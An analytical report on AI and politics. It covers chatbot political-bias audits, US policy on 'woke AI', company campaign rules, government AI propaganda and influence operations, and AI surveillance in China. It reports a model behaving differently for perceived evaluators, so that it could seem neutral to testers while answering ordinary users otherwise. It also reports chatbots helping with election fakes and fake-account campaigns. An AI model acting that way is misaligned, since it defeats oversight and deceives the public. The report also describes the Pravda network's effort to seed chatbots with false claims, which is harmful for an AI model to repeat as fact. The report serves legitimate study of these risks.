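A one-sentence introduction of the questioner moved all six models' answers from left of centre to right of centre. When no identity was given, the models usually classed the questioner as a researcher or pollster, and in a follow-up test 75% of their responses indicated that this person wanted the Democratic answer. On this interpretation, audits of a chatbot's politics partly measure its predictions about auditors.

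The introduction for conservatives began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as a request to answer in character. It would then be following an instruction more than flattering the user. Either way, a far-right voter who mentions his politics might get more agreeable answers than the questionnaires suggest.

Results also depend on the test's format. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on 300 variations of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the language, instructions and answer format strongly affected their scores. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models agreed most with the left on a policy questionnaire, but with parties of the centre on real Swiss referendums.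 Two models voted no on 83–94% of proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also compared models with real parliamentary votes, but still found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a clear bias against right-conservative parties. Gemini's 7% in the Washington Post test shows that a leading model can usually give both sides, so training on internet text doesn't make a strong lean unavoidable. However, The Decoder points out that the Post's method counts an answer as left-leaning even on topics where the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus.

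A model's political lean is also weak evidence of whom it helps. The commercial models behind the AfD's Alternita still wrote demands for "remigration". A chatbot that opposes the death penalty when asked for its own view may write an excellent speech in favour of it. To test whom models help, researchers would have to compare how often they refuse each side's requests and how good the resulting work is, which these questionnaires don't measure.

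### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI". It says the language models that federal agencies buy should seek the truth and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts the models' answers. That December the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts.

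The case for the order is that most tests find some political lean, and taxpayers of all parties pay for the government's software. A citizen who asks a federal agency's chatbot about a benefit shouldn't get one party's opinion of it. The order also leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to everyone else, and they already promise neutrality. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), said Claude was trained to be "politically even-handed".

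The case against an order on AI bias is that it would let the government, a major buyer of AI, decide what counts as neutral. If the order singles out a left-wing idea, companies learn which kind of bias will lose them a contract, and changing a model for every customer is usually cheaper than maintaining a separate one for the government. Schaul reports that Democrats feared AI would start tilting to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* says that pressure on companies to make their models more conservative to please officials would be alarming and undermine trust.

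There is little sign so far that the order has had this effect. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly in response to the political change in Washington. Most of Grok's documented changes came before the order, and several followed complaints from Musk. Almost a year after the order, GPT-5.5 still gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to the Washington Post.

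Compliance would also be hard to verify. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a model could seem neutral to a government tester by giving the answers it infers a Republican administration wants to hear, then answer the next user differently. A fair audit would have to ask the same questions in the voices of many different people. Without one, officials could punish a company they disliked by choosing an unfavourable test, and the company would struggle to prove them wrong. That would be much closer to an authoritarian practice, in Glasius's sense, than the text of the order is.

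### Company rules on campaigning

The companies' own rules affect campaigns more directly than questionnaires do, and they differ considerably from company to company. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, this covered both Alternita and a Democrat who drafts a leaflet with ChatGPT. The congressional candidates who reported paying OpenAI were therefore either using it only for office work or relying on loose enforcement.

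Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. A campaign may now use Claude to write a speech, but connecting it to a voter database, as one Californian campaign did, could come close to breaking the rule. Google's generative AI policy prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes intended to deceive, but had no general ban on campaigning.

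As written, all three companies' rules apply regardless of the user's ideology. Anthropic's and Google's rules restrict a party that wants to deceive people more than one that doesn't, while OpenAI's ban would apply to every party if the company enforced it fully.

xAI's restrictions are looser, at least in what Grok will do. Norden told Hendrix that the disallowed activities listed in Grok's published instructions included helping to build a nuclear bomb but not election disinformation. Grok mentioned this omission itself when it agreed to help the Brennan Center's researchers, and in a later test it helped them without mentioning it. The chatbot that was most willing to help with election fakes was therefore also the one that Republican campaign professionals used far more than Democratic ones.

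## Government propaganda: official posts, leaked files and company reports

Governments have some advantages over campaigns in publishing propaganda. People expect official accounts to be accurate, staff get paid even if their posts are unpopular, and the state can arrest the people it mocks. Some governments post AI content under their own names. Other governments' use of it is known only because a contractor's files leaked or an AI company caught their operators using its product. The evidence from official posts mostly concerns elected leaders, while leaks and company reports mostly concern China, Russia and Iran, which makes it difficult to compare governments.

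### Trump's posts

Donald Trump is the best-documented case. Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, counted 36 posts with AI content on his Truth Social account between his second inauguration and October 2025. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded opponents and three promoted a policy position. The New York Times counted at least 62 at about the same time. Such counts depend heavily on the period covered and on what the counter classes as AI.

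In a newer count, republished by The Irish Times (2026), the Financial Times found at least 75 AI posts in 2026 by late May. Trump posted 57 of them in the first three weeks of May, compared with eight in all of April. The pace seems to have stayed high into July, when Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026) reported more than 40 AI pictures on one Sunday. The Daily Beast (2026) counted 43 posts of all kinds in six hours that day, so Raw Story may have included some that weren't AI.

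Even so, AI content was a small part of the feed for most of the spring. Trump posted more than 2,700 times in the months the Financial Times covered, and less than 3% of those were known AI posts. In May, at his average of about 19 posts a day, the share would have been roughly 14%. The AfD's shares in 2024 were between 17% and 23%. The comparison is rough because the Financial Times's cautious method probably missed some AI posts, but it suggests that Trump's are famous mainly because he is president.

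Outsiders don't know who chooses the images. According to The Irish Times, an assistant often brings Trump printed drafts of posts, some of them repurposed from other accounts. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) found that just under a quarter of his posts were reshares from other social media. Near the end of his first term, the videos he posted came largely from the White House, Fox News and other right-leaning outlets. Now he can pick from a huge supply of amateur videos, many of them made with AI. Many of his images may therefore have started as supporters' jokes that nobody in government commissioned.

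In an AFP report carried by Malay Mail (2026), the political scientist Todd Belt suggested that Trump was "flooding the information environment" with positive images because he had failed to solve problems such as inflation and the war with Iran. If the posts were meant to improve his general popularity, they hadn't done so by September. *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* (Boak, 2026) cites a July poll in which 33% of adults approved of Trump's performance and 15% strongly approved, with strong approval down from 22% soon after he took office. The Republican strategist Kevin Madden thought the memes could energise the president's base but would not win over voters worried about prices. His view fits the experiments in which AI was good at getting existing supporters to act.

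### The joke defence

Trump and his staff usually defend the posts as humour. When a reporter mentioned that an image of him as pope had offended some Catholics, Trump replied, "They can't take a joke?" He added that somebody else had made the image. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a video of Trump dropping faeces on protesters from a jet was satire. The White House posted that nothing in the Constitution prevented it from publishing "banger memes". Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that the videos attract attention and that Trump, if asked, can say they were only a joke, parody or satire.

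The defence is reasonable as far as deception goes, since nobody who watched the jet video thought it had happened. Voters can decide for themselves whether a president should publish such things. But viewers can recognise a video as satire and still believe a false claim it supports. In Trump's most shared AI post up to October 2025, Hakeem Jeffries wears a sombrero and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says that nobody likes Democrats. The post supported the story that Democrats had shut down the government to give illegal immigrants free healthcare, which Tuquero calls false.

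The defence that an image is a joke fails when the image looks like a record of a real event. In October 2026, Trump posted before-and-after photographs of a White House column to show off restoration work, a trivial subject but not a joke. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), Google's detection tool flagged the picture as "made or edited with OpenAI", and the restored column had a different number of steps on each side.

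Trump has also used the existence of AI as an excuse. In September 2025, after a video appeared to show someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, an official told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump told reporters the video was AI-generated. He then described how a leader can benefit from general distrust, saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

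Henk van Ess, an expert in online research methods, told the Financial Times that the images follow "the Russian playbook with an American accent", because they glorify the leader and portray opponents as criminals or less than human. Many campaign posters in democracies have also done both, so the resemblance is weak evidence of authoritarian aims. Some of the subjects are stronger evidence. The Daily Beast mentions "Trump 2028" fantasies among the July posts, and the White House account had already published a mock magazine cover of Trump in a crown. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time, so a joke about ignoring that limit means something different when he makes it.

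### The arrest photograph

The most serious known case concerns Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. Federal agents arrested her in January 2026 over a protest at a church where a local immigration official was a pastor. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that about half an hour later the White House posted a version showing her weeping, with text calling her a "far-left agitator". NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the altered image as highly realistic, with no watermark or notice. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that Levy Armstrong responded with her own recording.

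The photograph was certainly altered, because the original exists, but it is less certain which tool was used. Google's detector looks for hidden markers that the company's AI tools add to images. It first indicated that Google's AI had altered the photograph, but a later test indicated that the image was authentic. Google couldn't explain the difference. If Noem had not already posted the original, the White House could have cited the second result to dismiss the accusation.

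Asked about the picture, the White House spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote that enforcement of the law would continue and "the memes will continue". In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to shield it from criticism by grouping it with the earlier cartoons. The Republican consultant Zach Henry defended the method, saying that people who spend their lives online would recognise a meme, and that grandparents who didn't would ask their families about it, which would spread it further. Henry's argument implies that some viewers would take the picture for a real photograph.

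Defence lawyers disagreed about how much the picture mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that some people might read the tears in it as guilt, and that he would use it to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby thought no judge would impose a meaningful penalty for it, and that the real outrage was turning a minor case into a federal one. According to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*, Levy Armstrong's own lawyer put the picture in a court filing as evidence of "nakedly obvious bad faith".

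The government would have arrested Levy Armstrong without AI, and a skilled retoucher could have added the tears. AI made the change quick enough to publish within half an hour, while people were still paying attention to the arrest. The case differs from campaign deepfakes because the state used a false image to humiliate a critic while prosecuting her. That is much closer to an authoritarian aim than a picture of Trump as Superman is, but Glasius's definition requires a sustained pattern, and this is a single incident.

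The Department of Homeland Security also makes content with AI. An official inventory lists Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly for editing public material, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos* calls this the first concrete evidence that the department uses such generators for public content, but adds that nobody can tell which posts were made with them. The department's immigration agencies have posted material celebrating "Christmas after mass deportations" and advertisements to recruit agents. These posts combine state power with nativist themes, so they are better evidence about far-right messaging than anything in the count of Republican advertisements. The inventory also lists AI for first drafts and summaries, which are ordinary uses in almost any large office.

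### Newsom and other officeholders

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, has used the same methods against Trump. From August 2025 his press office imitated the president's posts, including their capital letters and boasting, and added AI images. One image showed Newsom's face on Mount Rushmore, and another showed the musician Kid Rock, the commentator Tucker Carlson and a winged Hulk Hogan praying over the governor. Newsom said he was only following Trump's example, and that people who disliked his posts should worry more about the president's.

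Newsom's images would fit into Tuquero's largest category because they glorify an officeholder, although he meant readers to laugh at the vanity. They show that a Democrat in office will publish AI fantasy through a government account once a rival has made it normal. No one has counted Newsom's AI posts with the method used for Trump's, so we don't know whose make up a larger share of their total output. A governor mocking a president also has less power over his target than a president mocking someone whom federal agents have just arrested. A fair test would be whether Democratic officials also doctor photographs of people in custody.

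Presidents used memes before AI images became common. Joe Biden's White House embraced a picture of him with lasers for eyes when critics were calling him frail. Boak notes that Trump, now 80, faces similar questions about his health. Abroad, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's account posted an AI image of Trump wearing a Nobel medal, which Trump then shared. Earlier, in 2023, the Venezuelan socialist government's state television broadcast videos in which AI-generated presenters with American accents praised the country's economy.

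### GoLaxy's documents

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University, described nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents concern a propaganda system called GoPro, which GoLaxy intended to collect people's social media posts, work out what each person believed, use an AI model to write messages suited to that person, and send the messages from fake accounts that could adapt to replies.

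The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do and what data it collected, but weaker evidence of what it did. The company had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents refer to work aimed at Hong Kong around the security crackdown of 2020 and at Taiwan before its 2024 election, but do not show a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or profiling people psychologically.

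Companies that want government contracts tend to exaggerate how finished and successful their products are. To confirm that GoPro worked as described, investigators would have to find fake accounts and trace them to the system. Showing that it changed anyone's mind would be even harder. Its main selling point, tailoring messages to individuals, may make little difference, since tailoring added less than half a point in the British experiments.

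### Operators who showed ChatGPT their paperwork

Some propagandists have exposed their own files by asking a chatbot to edit them. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help undermining support for Japan's prime minister, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations against critics in China and abroad.

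OpenAI's investigators concluded that Chinese law enforcement was making a large, expensive and sustained effort to suppress dissent. This is some of the best evidence that a government used AI for an authoritarian aim, although the chatbot's known contribution was clerical. The status reports may also be unreliable, because an official reporting to a superior has as much reason to exaggerate as a company selling software.

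OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two more ambitious cases. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied the Indian diaspora. The operators controlled it through an invented woman, Mia Clark, and hired people in the region to do research, apparently without telling them about the Russian connection. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

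*OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. American political consultants also named internal documents as AI's most valuable use. The operators made some propaganda with ChatGPT too, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to require fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Much of the centre's published research, however, came from its unwitting employees.

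The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted very few likes or replies. The articles reached more people than the comments because editors had accepted them.

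Russian operators also faked credibility in an operation that OpenAI reported in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Several researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

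The reports also cover democracies and private firms. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts run by Stoic, an Israeli company that used AI to write articles, comments and biographies for fake people, and found that some of its activity concerned elections in India, according to KQED. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a marketing firm in the Philippines whose comments praised the country's president. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment. Anthropic said the campaigns were consistent with state-backed work but could not confirm that a government was involved.

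Google's January 2025 review of how governments misused Gemini found that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of the use by influence operations. They mostly used it for research, translation and drafting. Google saw no capabilities that would have been impossible without AI.

Most of the governments in these reports, including those of China and Iran, are authoritarian but not far right. They can still help the far right abroad when it suits them. The June 2025 report also covers accounts, probably of Russian origin, that posted in German in favour of the AfD before the federal election. Those posts don't show that the AfD itself used AI, because a foreign government can support a party without its knowledge.

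### How investigators find and rate operations

An AI company can see what a user typed, in which language, at what times and from what kind of connection, which outsiders can't. Both operations in the October report came through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The company can also search social media for text or images its model produced, and so link a ChatGPT account to accounts on X or Facebook. Operators' internal reports help most, because operators name their targets and describe their methods in them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts whose users revealed in work reports how they tried to avoid detection. These users also asked for code to log in to many social media accounts automatically.

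It is harder to identify who the operators work for. When an account in one Chinese operation posted the same images as accounts in another, OpenAI judged that this was not enough to show that the two were connected. A network can also work for a ministry, a contractor or both. OpenAI thought the people behind a June 2026 campaign against American data centres probably worked for a private Chinese technology company, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked bots used ChatGPT to attack US data centers*.

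To judge reach, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, devised before he joined the company. It has six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
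5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change in policy, or to violence or a call for it.

The data-centre campaign was in Category 1, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. The Iranian journalists reached Category 4 and the Russian research centre Category 5. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first high-impact influence campaigns OpenAI had reported.

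The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. A politician who denounces a forgery helps to spread it, but may also persuade people that it is false. View counts can also mislead. One Russian operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos with an AI newsreader, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers.

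The companies' reports are also a selective sample. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks of all kinds by October 2025, but nobody knows how many it missed. Careful operators who never paste their reports into a chatbot are less likely to get caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages, so each company may see only part of the work. A government that runs an open model on its own computers leaves nothing for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to find. China and Russia can both do that, so the operations in the reports may be the work of their less careful or worse-equipped contractors.

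The companies also have their own interests. All three are American and have sold their services to the US government, so they have less reason to look for covert American operations than for Chinese ones. OpenAI also builds data centres, so a report that blames foreign bots for attacks on data centres is convenient for it. But OpenAI's conclusion went against its interest, because it found that the bots had hardly any effect and so could not explain Americans' dislike of data centres. Finally, the reports cover only operations that hide who is behind them. The White House signs its posts, so the reports would not cover even the arrest photograph.

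### The Pravda network

Russia may also be trying to influence what chatbots tell people. The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, though its sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be meant for AI models. Models learn from text on the internet, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so they could repeat a false claim that appears on hundreds of pages.

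In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It put each claim to them as an innocent question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of their 450 responses, debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in the rest.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure in a test published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that August. Of 416 responses from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually to report or debunk the claim. The citations appeared mainly where reliable outlets had published little on the subject, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information and doubted that Russia had successfully manipulated the models.

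The two tests used different chatbots and questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was pushing and worded two thirds of its prompts to invite the false answer. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often ordinary users encounter them. Both tests also predate current models. In 2026 the leading chatbots nearly always rejected false claims about American elections, a subject with many reliable sources. An obscure claim about a Ukrainian village, covered only by Pravda sites, is still a harder test.

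### What AI has changed

It is well established that AI saves propagandists labour and makes translation easier. A few people in Iran can now pose as seven fluent journalists when writing to English-speaking editors, and a Russian content farm can publish the same story in several languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such farm, linked to the Rybar network, that used ChatGPT for translation. A small party or a texting company gets the same advantages from AI, so the reasons for ordinary adoption also explain most of what propagandists do with it.

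There is also good evidence that AI can increase the volume of propaganda. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a news site with links to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. Their paper, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, found that the site then published more than twice as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. When the researchers showed people articles from before and after the change, the newer ones were about as persuasive as the older ones.

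Nimmo said in 2024 that AI did not solve the problem of distribution, which is getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible. The October 2026 cases support this. The Russian operation depended on real employees and the Iranian one on real editors, while the mass-produced comments went almost unnoticed. OpenAI thought the operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The White House has no problem with distribution, since Trump has 12.6 million followers on Truth Social and news organisations report what he posts there. A government with a large audience can therefore get more from a free image generator than a secret agency can from thousands of fake accounts.

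## Surveillance across countries: purchases, exports and unrest

Governments can use AI to watch even people who never see their propaganda. AI surveillance is also better documented than propaganda. Researchers can compare police contracts and suppliers' sales announcements with newspaper reports of protests to check whether governments buy more of the technology when they face opposition.

### Police contracts and protests in China

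*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses data on government purchases of facial-recognition AI and on local unrest in China. The researchers started with almost three million contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019, and picked out those with companies that make facial-recognition AI. About 28,000 of these came from police forces and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. For unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 local protests, demands and threats (such as boycott threats) between 2014 and 2020.

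The researchers used news reports to measure unrest, even though China censors its press. They cite evidence that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and they found very similar levels of unrest in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia.

They counted incidents and contracts every quarter for each prefecture, an administrative area one level below a province. They compared each prefecture with itself at other times, because a big city such as Shanghai always has more protests and contracts than a small one. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents in a quarter, its security agencies signed about 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Those increases are one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) in unrest and 0.2 standard deviations in contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher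 before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

The order of events doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. A factory closure, for example, might bring workers onto the streets and also lead the police to buy facial recognition because they expect more theft. The researchers therefore used the weather, which neither protesters nor police control. Suppose that people in two similar cities plan to protest on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one city. If the police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition than the police in the other, the protest is probably the reason, because the weather determined which city had one.

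Bad weather can also cause unrest, for example if officials respond badly to a flood. The researchers gave a statistical program 18 kinds of daily weather data and let it find the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but it depended on how the program randomly divided the data. The median across 100 divisions was 0.24, so the lower figures are safer.

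Weather could also affect purchases, for instance, by damaging the local economy and leaving the police with less money. But the result hardly changed when the researchers accounted for local income and government revenue.

### Whether facial recognition reduced protest

Police buy the most facial recognition where protests are common, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make the technology appear to cause protests. The researchers instead tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect where security agencies already owned more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in what the agencies owned reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

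Facial recognition that banks, hospitals and schools had bought had no clear effect either, so the explanation isn't just that modern, well-run places have fewer protests. Caution is still warranted because the police chose where to buy the technology, and the same places may have suppressed protest in other ways the researchers couldn't measure. In two of the four versions of the analysis, the result for AI alone also narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

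This is still better evidence that AI can advance an authoritarian aim than anything from election campaigns. The incidents that became rarer were mostly ways of expressing a grievance. The study can't show whether the police identified the organisers or whether people stayed at home for fear of being recognised. It also doesn't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

In their data, police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, which fits the argument that AI lets rulers manage with fewer people. But more of the new recruits had desk jobs, which fits the objection that someone has to check what the software finds. Both could be true if AI eliminates more patrol jobs than it creates for analysts.

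The contracts also helped the companies. Firms need large amounts of data to train facial-recognition software, and police forces can supply video from street cameras. Two years after winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of them were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract was with another kind of agency in a similarly restless place. Beraja and colleagues call the security contracts "politically motivated", but they infer the motive from the timing, and some police forces may have wanted the technology to fight ordinary crime.

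### Who buys from China and the United States

The study of China has no comparison group, but a later paper by the same team does. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mainly from companies' announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The paper divides the 100 largest economies into 48 mature democracies and 52 weak democracies and autocracies. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

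| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made about twice as many deals as autocracies and weak democracies. The study's summary nevertheless describes the second group as "more likely to import surveillance AI". Both are correct, because the summary's claim is relative to imports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, and adjusts for the size of each economy. On that basis, a weak democracy or autocracy was about 4 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy another advanced technology from any given country, but only about half a percentage point less likely to buy surveillance AI. These governments therefore buy more surveillance AI than would be expected from their other purchases, but not more than mature democracies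 do.

The two groups differ more in where they buy surveillance AI. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports did not show this pattern. Chinese foreign aid did not explain it, and neither did decisions by IBM, Microsoft and Google to restrict some of their sales, because a weaker version of the pattern existed before the first of these restrictions in 2018.

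Weak democracies and autocracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese supplier in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The researchers found no such increase in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. This is the most direct evidence that authoritarian governments buy AI surveillance for different reasons from democracies, but it isn't very strong. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and annual figures can't show whether a deal came before or after a protest in the same year. The researchers also grouped weak democracies with autocracies, so the result isn't specific to autocracies.

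Among weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more surveillance technology from China in years of high unrest also had a greater decline in election quality. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline. A government that wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Buying from the United States in such years was associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain, so the supplier's nationality may matter less than the buyer's intentions.

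Only one of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest later became a stable democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What an index of buyers can show

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counts countries instead of deals. His *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* found that at least 97 of 179 countries used AI for public surveillance. Of these, 78 had facial recognition in public places, 69 had "smart policing" tools such as crime prediction, 64 had city-wide sensor networks and 38 monitored social media.

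*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) classes 52 of the 97 countries on its index as democracies. Since the V-Dem Institute classes about half of the world's countries as democracies, a democracy was roughly as likely as an autocracy to be on the index. The real figures may differ, because journalists and campaigners in democracies can more easily find out what the police have bought. The export study started from Feldstein's list of sources, so the index is not fully independent of it.

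Having a surveillance system is ordinary adoption, because governments of all kinds want to catch criminals and manage traffic, and prices have fallen. The index doesn't separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones, and buyers can use the same technology very differently, which a list of purchases wouldn't show. For example, American police used facial recognition to identify people who had stormed the Capitol in January 2021, while Indian authorities used it to track down protesters.

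Some systems hardly work. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed level over the next few years. One Kenyan smart-city project had barely started after 13 years. People Feldstein consulted in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater", meant to intimidate people but with little effect on safety.

The supplier is also a poor guide to how a government will use surveillance equipment. Saudi Arabia hired China's Huawei for its "safe cities", bought facial-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and got systems for intercepting internet traffic from Britain's BAE. In France, the mayor of Marseille planned a predictive-policing project with thousands of cameras from the Chinese company ZTE.

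### Language models in Chinese censorship and courts

These studies cover the period before ChatGPT, when surveillance AI mostly recognised faces and sorted data. Language models can also analyse the meaning of what people write. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, examined how China uses these models. They drew on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of the models.

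Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the online censorship in China. It scans huge amounts of material, flags possible violations and deletes banned posts within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors suggested that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements that the software can't. The researchers expect this need to shrink as the technology improves. For now, their evidence supports a limited version of the argument about control, that AI greatly increases what each censor can do but doesn't replace all of them.

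Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring their own services. This has created a market for AI censorship systems, which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built and sell to smaller companies. A company may buy such a system simply because it is cheaper than hiring people, even though the aim of the law is authoritarian.

The law also covers the models. A national standard from 2025 requires developers to reject any source of training data that contains more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" material, and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Regulations also prohibit output that incites subversion or harms the national image, so AI companies have to treat some political criticism as a safety problem.

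Developers can block such output with a filter on the finished service or by training the model to avoid it. Users can easily escape a filter by downloading a model with publicly available weights and running it on their own computers. Training is harder to undo. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, censored political topics in several languages, and that smaller models trained on its output inherited this censorship. Someone outside China could therefore get censored answers from a product built on R1 without any Chinese official being involved.

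Other governments besides China's also want AI models to follow their politics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety methods can also serve censors, lists similar efforts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

Ryan and colleagues also found that China uses AI throughout its criminal justice system, from police surveillance to prisons. The government is pressing courts to use AI to draft routine paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. iFlyTek, a Chinese company, is one of the main suppliers of language models for this work.

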